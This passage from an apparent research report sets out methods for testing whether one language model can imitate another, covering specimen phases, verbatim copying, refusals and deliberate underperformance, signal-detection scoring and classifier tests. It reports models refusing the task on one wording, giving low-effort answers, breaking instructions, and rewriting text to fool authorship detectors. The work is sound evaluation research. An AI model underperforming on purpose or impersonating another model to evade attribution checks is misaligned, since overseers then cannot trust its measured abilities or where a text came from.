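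Finally, target texts and imitations should be equally common, and the distinguisher should know this. *Know Thyself?* (2025) used texts from ten models, so a model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time. St. Amand and colleagues told judges who saw one text at a time that half the texts were their own. The GTT instructions don't mention the odds, so each distinguisher must guess how likely an imposter is.

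### Knowledge of the target

An imitator may fail because it can't write like the target or because it lacks information about how the target writes. The password example shows the difference most clearly, since an imitator that fails because it lacks the password may still imitate the target perfectly in every other way.

In the specimen phase, the imitator can study the target before trying to imitate it. In the version that Mitropolsky and colleagues ran, the imitator could exchange up to 20 rounds of messages with a fresh copy of the target, called the specimen, and could end the phase early by writing "STOP". The specimen wasn't told what was going on. The imitator kept the record of this exchange when it met the distinguisher, another fresh copy of the target that hadn't seen the exchange.

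The results were mixed. This table gives the average share of conversations in which the other eight models accepted an imitator as one of their own.

| Imitator | Without specimen | With specimen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 18.8% |
| Average of all nine models | 63.0% | 61.1% |

Gemini's imitation of Opus went from clearly detectable to essentially indistinguishable. In a smaller experiment with a fixed number of questions, one question to the specimen was enough for Gemini to pass every time, though further questions didn't help consistently. But Gemini's imitation of Mistral Large got worse, and so did Ministral's imitation of Qwen. The researchers read ten transcripts from pairs where the specimen had made the imitation worse, and found that imitators sometimes reduced what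 they had seen to a checklist or a slogan and then exaggerated it. This may explain the worse results, but ten transcripts chosen from the bad cases can't establish how common the problem is. Most pairs also had only ten conversations that included the specimen phase, so some of the changes may be noise.

An imitator's failure is better evidence of poor skill if it has seen some of the target's replies than if it hasn't. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because the imitator may have asked the target the wrong questions. An experimenter can remove that problem by giving every imitator the same set of the target's replies.

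The type of information the imitator receives also matters. Among three models that Babu and colleagues tested, normal fidelity to one another was 0.863. When a model received the target's choices on half of the questions and then answered the other half, fidelity was 0.855. When it received the target's answers to the test questions themselves, fidelity rose to 0.960. The models could evidently follow explicit answers, but they didn't work out the target's preferences from examples. The targets' descriptions of themselves didn't help either, so an imitator that spends the specimen phase asking the target to describe itself may not learn much.

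Prior exposure is harder to control. Eight of the nine models in the GTT came out between December 2025 and early March 2026, so few can have been trained on much text by the exact versions they had to imitate. They probably drew on what they had learned about earlier versions. Nobody outside the companies can search the training data to check. Desai and colleagues found a rough substitute in asking a model how familiar it is with a writer. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of stories by people it described as very familiar, and fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar. The study tested recognition of human authors, but an experimenter could ask an imitator the same question about each target before the test, then compare how well it imitates familiar and unfamiliar ones.

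A distinguisher may also lack information about the model being imitated. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, while the frontier models in the study did so for at most 35% of texts from eight other companies' models. If such a judge accepts an imitation of one of those other models, it may be because it can't recognize the original model's writing. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest letting an outside distinguisher question a specimen as well, but they haven't tried it.

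### Copying instead of imitating

An imitator that has seen samples of the target's text can pass by repeating them. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) found a case of this with human targets. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was especially consistent and gave six language models three reviews by one reviewer at a time. Each model was asked to write a new review of 600 to 900 words in the same style about a different kind of product. The simple instructions asked only for the same style, while the complex ones gave more guidance and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases. Every model wrote 400 reviews, and the researchers cut them all to about the same length.

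The researchers scored the results with a program that represents a text's style as a list of numbers, so that the distance between two texts can be calculated. On real reviews, the average distance was 0.197 between two texts by the same person and 0.371 between texts by different people. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the originals was below 0.265, the value that best separated the two kinds of pairs.

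| Model | Average distance | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly (simple / complex instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.435 | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% | 34 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |

Gemini copied hundreds of sentences from the samples, which a style score alone would have counted as good imitation. It looked like by far the best imitator until the researchers searched for repeated text. Telling it not to copy barely reduced the number of copied sentences. In other places it changed a few words, for example replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in an otherwise identical sentence. Its imitations were also closer to the originals when they shared more words with them, which was not true of any other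 model.

The amount an imitation copies from its target's writing should be compared with how much the target repeats itself, rather than with zero. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three reviews by each person with three others by the same person, they found 58 identical sentences. People have favourite phrases, and most of the models repeated fewer of them than the real authors did, so an instruction not to copy can make an imitation less faithful. When the target is a language model, the equivalent baseline is the overlap between two sets of its replies to different questions.

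Whether copying should count depends on the claim. In the password example, copying is all there is to imitate, so the imitator should pass. If the claim is that the imitator has learned how the target writes, the test should use topics that the samples don't cover, and results should also be reported without the imitations that overlap with the samples more than the target's own texts do. An imitator trained against a detector can take a similar shortcut by learning to exploit that detector's weaknesses, so the detector used for scoring should not be used in training.

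### Refusal and underperformance

Some models decline to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara left Perplexity out of their comparison because it kept refusing. Hermes 3 70B wrote a description of itself when Babu and colleagues asked for one, but when they explained that the text would be used to reproduce its behaviour in another system, it refused at two of the three lengths they requested. It complied on a second attempt. An experimenter who asked only once would have recorded an inability, when the refusal was a reaction to the wording and didn't occur every time.

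A test can also record refusals as ordinary answers. Babu and colleagues' program took the first A or B it found in each reply, so it counted "I cannot select A or B" as A. They rescored their main comparisons without such replies, and no result changed by more than 0.003. This check takes little work, and any test that reads verdicts automatically should include it.

An imitator may also stop imitating partway through a conversation. In one GTT conversation, Opus was posing as Gemini when the distinguisher asked whether it might be an Anthropic model under instructions to call itself Gemini, and Opus admitted that it was. The distinguisher reached the right verdict, but the conversation measured how long Opus would keep up the pretence rather than how well it could write like Gemini. Evaluators should count such confessions separately. Distinguishers probably ask these questions when they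 are already suspicious, so simply dropping the conversations would make the imitator look better than it is.

Some distinguishers in the GTT also broke their instructions by giving a verdict in their first message, before their partner had written anything. Mitropolsky and colleagues kept those verdicts in the scores. The verdicts carry no information about the imitator, so it would be useful to see the results without them.

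A distinguisher may also put little effort into the task, which is harder to notice. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the writers of Reddit comments. For users it labeled a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For users very familiar to it, accuracy rose only from 88% to 89%. A test at default settings may therefore understate a distinguisher's ability most when it has limited knowledge of the target.

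One check is to give each participant a similar task that it should be able to do. Babu and colleagues wrote three short policies, such as one that favours caution and human oversight, and had a model answer their questions while following one of the policies. Other models that received the same policy moved significantly closer to that model's answers in 17 of 18 cases, so a general unwillingness to take on another model's preferences does not explain their failure with ordinary self-descriptions. For a distinguisher, the experimenter can use a pair of models that differ by a known amount. After these checks, the experimenter can reword the instructions, raise the reasoning effort and see whether the scores improve.

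Researchers with access to a model's weights can also train it for the task. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models on a few hundred examples to recognise their own text, and their accuracy generally improved, even in formats the training hadn't included. Such a gain is hard to interpret because training may bring out an ability the model wasn't using or teach it a new one.

If a score improves, the earlier one understated what the model could do. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its limit or may still be performing below it, and behavioural tests alone cannot show which. Each score is therefore a lower bound on that participant's ability. Successful imitation looks harder than it is if the imitator makes a weak effort, and easier if the distinguisher does.

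## Separating a distinguisher's sensitivity from its bias

A controlled test counts how many real copies of the target and how many imitations the distinguisher accepted. Such results reflect both the quality of the evidence and the caution of whoever decides, as Wixted explains in *Signal Detection Theory* (2026). Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of caution. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give an example from medicine in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In the 1940s, radiologists found that they classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some needed less evidence than others before they called an image abnormal.

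### Evidence and the cut-off

The theory assumes that each conversation gives the distinguisher some amount of evidence that its partner is the target. This amount varies between conversations, both for real copies of the target and for imitations, so each source produces a spread of values. The two spreads overlap unless the imitation is very poor. The distinguisher sets a cut-off and answers "target" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Accepting a real copy is a hit, and accepting an imitation is a false alarm. The hit rate is the genuine-target acceptance rate g, and the false-alarm rate is the imitator's acceptance rate a.

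In the simplest version, both spreads are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(g) − z(a).

The function z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If a distinguisher accepts 84% of real copies, the centre of their distribution lies about one standard deviation above the cut-off. If it also accepts 16% of imitations, the centre of their distribution lies about one standard deviation below the cut-off. The two centres are then about two standard deviations apart, so d′ is about 2.

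The criterion c measures bias. It is the distance from the midpoint between the two centres to the cut-off:

c = −½[z(g) + z(a)].

A positive c means a leaning towards "not the target". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

This table shows one distinguisher and one imitator with d′ fixed at 2. Only the cut-off changes.

| Criterion c | Real copies accepted | Imitations accepted | Accuracy |
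|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 99% | 69% | 65% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 65% |

The imitator's acceptance rate ranges from 69% to less than 1%, even though the imitation and the distinguisher's ability to detect it stay the same. Accuracy is highest when c is 0, where it equals Φ(d′/2). Φ, the inverse of z, converts a number of standard deviations back into a rate.

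A cut-off away from the midpoint can be the right choice. If there are r imitations for every real copy, the best criterion is ln(r)/d′, so a distinguisher that expects mostly imitations should be strict. Language models don't adjust to such odds very accurately. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six models, before and after their training as assistants, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. When told how common AI texts were, the models adjusted their answers too little before this training, and most adjusted them too much after it.

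Models of similar ability can have opposite biases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how models decide whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. On one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases. Size doesn't determine bias either, because two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had opposite biases on the researchers' own test. They also shifted the bias by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. This raised one Mistral model's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%, while its accuracy fell by only three percentage points.

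Part of a model's apparent caution may be a preference for one answer word. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, so that "No" meant "act". In 4 of 16 models, a preference for "No" explained nearly all of the caution. An imitation test can use the same method. If the criterion is 0.8 when 1 means "same model" and 0.2 when 1 means "different model", the average, 0.5, is the leaning towards rejection, and half the difference, 0.3, is the preference for a digit.

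### Verdicts, forced choices and ratings

A single pair of acceptance rates describes the distinguisher at one cut-off. If we moved the cut-off from very strict to very lenient and plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, we would get the ROC curve. A distinguisher that can't tell the sources apart produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it, and a perfect one produces an area of 1. With two normal distributions of equal spread, the area (the chance that a random target text gives more evidence for "target" than a random imitation) is

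area = Φ(d′/√2).

The √2 appears because the difference between two independent pieces of evidence has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of either one.

**Yes/no verdicts.** The distinguisher meets one partner and gives one verdict, as in the GTT. This resembles most practical situations, since an auditor usually has one suspicious service to judge. Measuring sensitivity in this format requires both acceptance rates. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), people chatted for up to five minutes with a person or a program and then said which it was. They judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of its games and real people to be human in only 66%, so d′ was about 0.4, whereas guessing would give 0. They judged ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to be human in 22% of its games, so its d′ was about 1.2. These values pool the verdicts of many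 judges, which Stanislaw and Todorov recommend only when the judges have similar sensitivity and bias.

In a **forced-choice** test, the distinguisher sees a target text and an imitation side by side and has to pick the target. It can choose whichever has more evidence of being the target, so it needs no cut-off. GPT-5.4's tendency to reject almost every text would do no harm here, because it has to accept one of the two.

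Forced choice is easier than giving a verdict on one text, and the scores need adjusting before anyone compares them. Its expected accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve, so

d′ = √2 · z(accuracy).

With a d′ of 1, a distinguisher is right 76% of the time in a forced-choice test, but at most 69% of the time in a yes/no test. Someone who compared the percentages directly would think the forced-choice test had a better distinguisher or a worse imitator.

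The same adjustment applies if the experimenter treats "the first text is the target" as the "yes" answer and calculates z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), because the result is √2 times too large. This method is useful because it corrects for a preference for one position. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the target comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average accuracy of 70% gives a d′ of 0.74, while z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), divided by √2, gives 0.91. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* warns that forced choice is free of bias only if the judge favours neither position. GPT-4, for example, leaned towards the first answer in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

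**Confidence ratings.** The distinguisher judges one partner and says how sure it is. Each boundary between adjacent ratings can serve as a cut-off, so a six-point scale gives five points on the ROC curve. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models to judge German chat messages using five versions of the instructions. No model called more than 16% of the AI-written messages "AI" under any version. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's ratings gave an area under the curve between 0.69 and 0.90, or a d′ of roughly 0.7 to 1.8. Opus usually suspected the AI's messages more than the human ones, but this rarely changed its verdict.

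GPT-5.4-mini's ratings gave areas under the ROC curve between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Laubrock points out that bias can't cause this, because changing the cut-off affects all texts alike. The model must have responded to real differences between the texts but associated them with the wrong source.

Raising the temperature can't replace ratings as a way to trace the ROC curve. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this with three small models that answered factual questions, using the probability each model gave its answer as the evidence that the answer was right. A higher temperature moved the criterion, but it also raised the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15, whereas changing the cut-off would leave the area unchanged. A rating scale also has an advantage over a "not sure" option. *Socially fluent AI decouples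 conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could identify AI teammates, left "not sure" answers out of d′, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. A rating scale would keep them.

### The GTT's counts, scored again

In their main experiment, Mitropolsky and colleagues tested all 81 combinations of imitator and distinguisher among their nine models, including each model with itself. They ran 40 conversations for each of the nine combinations among Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and 25 for each of the other 72, or 2,160 in total. The distinguisher opened the conversation and could send up to 40 messages, but no conversation lasted more than ten rounds. Across this experiment and the version with a specimen, about 89% of the conversations with any questioning included questions about identity, style or similar cues, and about 63%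 included questions on substance, such as mathematics, logic or facts.

The researchers published the exact counts for several pairs. Some totals are slightly below 40 because the researchers removed conversations in which their program had wrongly recorded an answer quoted in a question as the verdict.

Before calculating d′, we have to deal with rates of 0 and 1, for which z is infinite. Opus accepted all 40 of GPT-5.4's imitations, but this doesn't mean that it would accept every one of a million. The log-linear correction adds half an acceptance and one conversation:

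corrected rate = (acceptances + 0.5) / (conversations + 1).

With this correction, 40 out of 40 becomes 0.988. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, it works reasonably well, and its advocates apply it to every rate, extreme or not. A more common correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with 1 − 0.5/n, where n is the number of conversations. However, this second correction gives biased estimates of sensitivity.

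For Opus judging Gemini, the corrected rates are 39.5/41 = 0.963 and 18.5/41 = 0.451. Their z values are 1.79 and −0.12, so d′ is 1.91. The table below uses log-linear corrected rates for every d′ and uncorrected rates for the advantage.

| Target and distinguisher | Imitator | Real copies accepted | Imitations accepted | Advantage | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
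| Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 0.26 | 1.91 |
| Opus 4.6 | Qwen3 32B | 39 of 40 | 1 of 25 | 0.47 | 3.37 |
| Opus 4.6 | Ministral 8B | 39 of 40 | 0 of 25 | 0.49 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | 38 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 | 38 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 0.26 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ministral 8B | 38 of 40 | 1 of 25 | 0.46 | 3.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 32B | 38 of 40 | 0 of 25 | 0.48 | 3.62 |
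| GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 39 | 2 of 38 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | 7 of 39 | 1 of 40 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Ministral 8B | Qwen3 32B | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 32B | Ministral 8B | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | −0.02 | −0.27 |

For any one distinguisher, all three scores rank the imitators in the same order. The genuine-target acceptance rate is the same in each row, so the advantage and d′ both fall as the imitator's acceptance rate rises. The rankings can differ only when we compare results from different distinguishers.

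Opus accepted 45% of Gemini's imitations of Opus, and GPT-5.4 accepted 5% of Gemini's imitations of GPT-5.4, which makes Gemini look far better at imitating Opus. Advantage and d′ reverse the order because they account for GPT-5.4 also rejecting its own copies. Advantage is 0.26 for Opus and 0.06 for GPT-5.4, and d′ is 1.91 and 0.63, where lower values mean better imitation. GPT-5.4's strictness also skews average acceptance rates. It rejected nearly all of Gemini's and Opus's imitations, which lowers their averages but not its own, because GPT-5.4 was not scored on imitating itself.

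The advantage understates what a very strict distinguisher can do, because it can't exceed half the genuine-target acceptance rate. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the advantage could reach only 0.09, even against an imitator that wrote gibberish. If the theory's assumptions hold, moving the cut-off to the midpoint would raise accuracy against Gemini from 56% to 62% for GPT-5.4 and from 76% to 83% for Opus.

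The advantage and d′ can also rank results differently. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told Opus to avoid questions of style and identity and ask the hardest questions it could check, it accepted 20 of Gemini's 25 imitations and all 25 real copies. The advantage was 0.10, smaller than Gemini's 0.13 against GPT-5.4 in the table, but d′ was 1.27, larger than Gemini's 1.04. A gap between 80% and 100% acceptance gives a larger d′ than a similar gap near 50%, because a larger shift in evidence is needed to produce it.

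The criterion, c, is less useful for describing a distinguisher on its own, because it is measured from a midpoint that moves with the imitator. Opus's c runs from −2.02 against GPT-5.4 to 0.14 against Ministral, although Opus had the same instructions each time and wasn't told which model was the imitator. A better measure is −z(g), the cut-off's position relative to the centre of the target's own distribution. Opus's cut-off is 1.79 standard deviations below the average real copy and Gemini's is 1.55 below, but GPT-5.4's is 0.89 above. With Gemini as the imitator, GPT-5.4's cut-off would be the best if there were about two imitations for every real copy. GPT-5.4 may have overestimated the share of imitations, which it had to guess.

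### Where d′ can mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that the target's evidence and the imitator's are equally spread out. If they aren't, d′ changes with the cut-off even when the overlap stays the same. Unequal spreads can be detected from ratings but not from yes/no counts. Converting both axes of the ROC curve to z values gives a straight line whose slope is the imitator's standard deviation divided by the target's, so equal spreads give a slope of 1.

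Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 in tests of whether models' confidence distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones. With a slope of s, the measure to use instead of d′ is

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [s · z(g) − z(a)].

If s were 0.52 in the GTT, Gemini's scores would be 1.32 against Opus and 1.33 against GPT-5.4, rather than 1.91 and 0.63, and the large difference between them would nearly vanish. If the imitations were the more varied source instead, the difference would grow. The slope for judgments of authorship in the GTT is unknown because the distinguishers gave no ratings, so comparisons between a very strict judge and a very lenient one are uncertain.

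Small samples affect d′ most when an acceptance rate is near 0 or 1. If Opus had accepted all 40 of its own copies instead of 39, each of its d′ values would be 0.46 higher. One more acceptance of Gemini would lower that pair's d′ by only 0.06. The d′ for GPT-5.4 imitating Opus is negative because of that one rejected copy. A negative value would mean that GPT-5.4 seemed more like Opus than Opus itself did. In the repeat with reworded instructions, Opus accepted 17 of 20 imitations and all 20 real copies, and d′ was 1.01.

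The choice of correction also affects which imitation has the higher d′. In the table, Qwen's imitation of Ministral has a higher d′ than Gemini's imitation of GPT-5.4, 0.77 against 0.63. With the correction that changes only extreme rates, the order reverses, 0.65 against 0.70, so these two results are too close to rank.

When nearly every answer is the same, d′ and c can't separate sensitivity from bias. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell items they had perceived from items they had imagined, and their hit rate stayed near 100%. Both measures then depended only on the false-alarm rate, so a model could appear sensitive because it rarely gave one of the answers. GPT-5.4 reached the opposite extreme under the reworded GTT instructions, rejecting all 19 of its own copies, all 20 imitations by Gemini and all 19 by Opus. The corrected d′ is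 close to 0 for both imitators, but those conversations contain no evidence that either imitated GPT-5.4 well.

Even an accurate d′ depends on both the imitator and the judge. Gemini's d′ of 0.63 against GPT-5.4 could mean that Gemini imitates it well or that GPT-5.4 can't recognise its own copies. GPT-5.4 accepted only 18% of its own copies, and its average accuracy against all eight imitators was 55%, so it accepted about 8% of imitations. Those eight included Ministral and Qwen, whose imitations Opus and Gemini almost always rejected. The low d′ is therefore probably due more to GPT-5.4's weakness as a judge than to Gemini's skill as an imitator.

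## Measuring how much the text gives away

GPT-5.4 rejected most of its own copies, so we can't use its verdicts to measure how far Gemini's imitations differed from the original. We can instead compare the texts directly. If a trained classifier sorts them accurately, the texts contain differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The imitation is probably close if several good methods all fail to distinguish them.

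### Training a classifier on labelled texts

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. Collect equally many texts from the two sources and label each text with its source.
2. Shuffle the texts and divide them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Work out how likely such an accuracy would be if the two sources were the same.

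Both language models should answer the same prompts, and all answers to one prompt should go into the same set, whether training or test. The classifier is then tested only on prompts it has never seen, so it has to rely on patterns in the writing that carry over from one prompt to another.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models from 2024 wrote an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained on 10,000 and tested on the other 1,000. The classifier named the right model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was at least 97.2% for every pair of the five models. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart. For pairs among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy ranged from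 63.1% to 85.5%.

None of these models was trying to imitate another, so the figures measure the differences an imitator would have to remove. Changing the length and formatting of answers is unlikely to be enough. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to write at most 100 words in a single paragraph, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Telling them to avoid lists, bold text and other formatting reduced it to 91.4%. Shuffling the words in each answer made little difference, so much of the evidence is in which words a model uses.

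The fifth step is necessary because accuracy doesn't measure statistical significance. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing the two, and points out that a small departure from 50% can be very unlikely to arise by chance. A classifier that is right on 5,200 of 10,000 test texts is only 52% accurate, but guessing would do that well about once in 30,000 attempts. A classifier that is right on 12 of 20 texts is 60% accurate, but guessing would do at least that well a quarter of the time.

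The standard deviation of the accuracy of random guessing on n independent test texts is 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 texts. Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell compressed models from the originals, using 1,000 texts from each version. On those 2,000 texts, random guessing should score between about 47.8% and 52.2% in 95% of cases, and all 32 of their results fall in that range.

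The formula accounts only for chance variation in which texts end up in the test set. A classifier retrained on different examples or from a different random starting point will score a little differently. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) therefore also reports the average and spread over repeated training runs. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, so ten replies from one conversation don't count as ten separate texts.

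Shuffling the labels gives a baseline that doesn't depend on such assumptions. The experimenter assigns the labels "target" and "imitator" at random, retrains the classifier and records its accuracy, then repeats this many times. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes this as the method to use when the standard formula isn't valid, for instance because the same texts were used for training and testing. A flexible classifier tested on its own training texts might score 90% with random labels because it has memorised the labels, so its accuracy with the true labels would have to exceed 90%. If 3 of 999 shuffles give an accuracy at least as high as the true labels do, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.004. When both models have answered the same prompts, the experimenter should swap labels only within a prompt, so that every prompt keeps one text under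 each label.

### Why a classifier gives only a lower bound

The separability of two sources is the accuracy of the best possible test, and a given classifier can fall short of it. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) notes that a researcher can get a flatteringly low score by spending too little time on the classifier. Someone who wants to show that an imitator is good therefore has a reason to stop improving the classifier early.

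A weak classifier can make models look much more alike than they are. Sun and colleagues trained several classifiers on the same texts from four base models, meaning models not yet trained as assistants. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, identified the source 66.0% of the time, while one built on the more recent LLM2vec reached 87.3%. The number of training texts also matters, and accuracy in these experiments levelled off only at about 10,000.

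Methods can also differ in what they miss. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) used 600 passages of 500 words, each with two continuations, one by the original author and one by GPT-4o. One method chose the continuation whose style was numerically closer to the passage. The other asked GPT-4o which continuation was human.

| Type of text | Style comparison | GPT-4o as judge |
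|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
| Academic | 55% | 73% |
| News | 84% | 67% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% |
| Film and television scripts | 95% | 68% |
| Spoken | 100% | 33% |
| All | 82% | 68% |

Using the better method for each type of text would have given an accuracy of about 89%, higher than either method alone. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because this chooses the better method after seeing the results. The best accuracy from several different methods is a tighter lower bound on how much the text gives away than a single method's accuracy.

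An experimenter who reports a low score from a classifier should also report how well the same classifier distinguishes other pairs of models when given the same number of training texts, and whether its accuracy was still rising after training on all the available texts.

### How topics and overfitting inflate the score

A lower bound holds only if the classifier has learned differences between the sources themselves, not something that happens to correlate with them. If the target's texts answer programming questions and the imitator's answer requests for stories, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy by looking for computer code. Testing with shuffled labels doesn't reveal this problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between source and topic. Giving both models the same prompts removes the problem.

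Even when both models are given the same prompts, dividing the texts carelessly between training and test sets distorts the classifier's accuracy, sometimes by lowering it. Suppose each model wrote one text about volcanoes, and the target's text is in the training set while the imitator's is in the test set. A classifier that has learned to associate volcanoes with the target will wrongly attribute the imitator's text to the target. If this happens with many prompts, accuracy can fall below 50%.

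Conversations are harder because the distinguisher chooses the questions. It may ask a partner it suspects who made it, but chat about poetry with one it finds convincing. A classifier that reads the whole transcript could then infer the distinguisher's suspicions from its questions, and its accuracy would reflect the distinguisher's skill, which the measurement was supposed to exclude. Removing the distinguisher's messages helps, but the replies still show what the questions were about. It is safer to ask fresh copies of both models the same questions and classify their answers.

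Style comparisons can also confuse topic with style. Abbas describes how the makers of that study's style measure dealt with this by training it on sets of three messages. Two were by one person in different conversations, and the third was by someone else in the same conversation as one of the first two. The measure had to learn to place the two messages by the same person closer together, although their topics differed.

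A classifier may also fail because the imitations differ in topic or task from its training texts, however good or bad the imitations are. In Sun and colleagues' tests on other collections of prompts, accuracy stayed above 88%. But Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, found losses of 10 to 70 percentage points when they trained classifiers on summaries of one kind of document and tested them on another. Choosing among five possible sources, classifiers trained on summaries of scientific papers were 97% accurate on other papers and 28% accurate on chat dialogues. They had far fewer training texts than Sun and colleagues' classifiers, which may explain part of the difference.

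Overfitting also inflates accuracy when an experimenter tries many classifiers and reports the best score. If twenty classifiers all guess at random, the best will score about 53% on 1,000 test texts. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing a classifier on a separate development set and using the test set only once.

### Keeping the detectors out of development

An imitator can also overfit to the detector its developers use to adjust it. Yuan and colleagues designed their evaluation around this risk when they studied whether rewriting one model's summary could make classifiers attribute it to another model.

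They collected summaries that four commercial models, from Google, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, had written of news stories, scientific papers, dialogues and how-to articles. For each type of document they made two collections that shared no documents, each divided into 800 documents for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing. They used the first collection to develop the rewriting system, including a classifier that the system could consult. They used the second only to train and test the detectors that produced the final scores, and they never consulted those detectors while building the system.

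Each type of document had four such detectors, three based on different neural language models and one based only on how often words occur. Using several kinds guards against rewrites that exploit a weakness specific to one. On unmodified summaries, the detectors identified the right model 85.9% of the time on average, ranging from 76% for dialogues to 97% for scientific papers, compared with 25% for guessing. This accuracy has to be established first, because fooling a detector that can't recognise the originals isn't evidence of good imitation. The word-frequency detector did nearly as well as the others.

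Yuan and colleagues distinguished how often the detector no longer attributed a summary to its source model from how often it attributed the summary to the chosen target. A single "fooled the detector" score would merge the two. For example, if a GPT summary rewritten to resemble Gemini's is classified as Grok's, it no longer resembles its source but doesn't resemble its target either. Across all the methods they compared, the detector no longer named the source for 61% to 86% of summaries, but it named the target for only 20% to 61%.

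Chance explains part of the lower figures. With four labels, text from a paraphrasing program that wasn't told which model to imitate would still get the target's label in a third of the cases where it lost the source's. The method with the lowest scores lost the source's label in 61.3% of cases and got the target's in 20.4%, which is a third of 61.3%. Only the excess over that third is evidence of imitation. Testing only whether the target wrote the text, rather than which of several models did, avoids this confusion.

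The result also depends on which labels the detectors can choose from. Detectors with four labels attributed the rewritten news summaries to the target 70% of the time. With a fifth label, for one of Google's open Gemma models, the figure for the same summaries was 41%. A detector has to choose from its list, so some texts counted as the target's only because the list had nothing closer.

Targeted rewriting can mislead attribution, so even a detector that is accurate on unmodified text can't prove where a text came from.

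### Comparing samples with a kernel

A classifier may need thousands of examples to reach its full accuracy. A kernel two-sample test needs no training. It uses a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two answers are, and asks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If x and x′ are answers from the target and y and y′ are answers from the imitator, all to the same prompt, then

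MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where k is the kernel.

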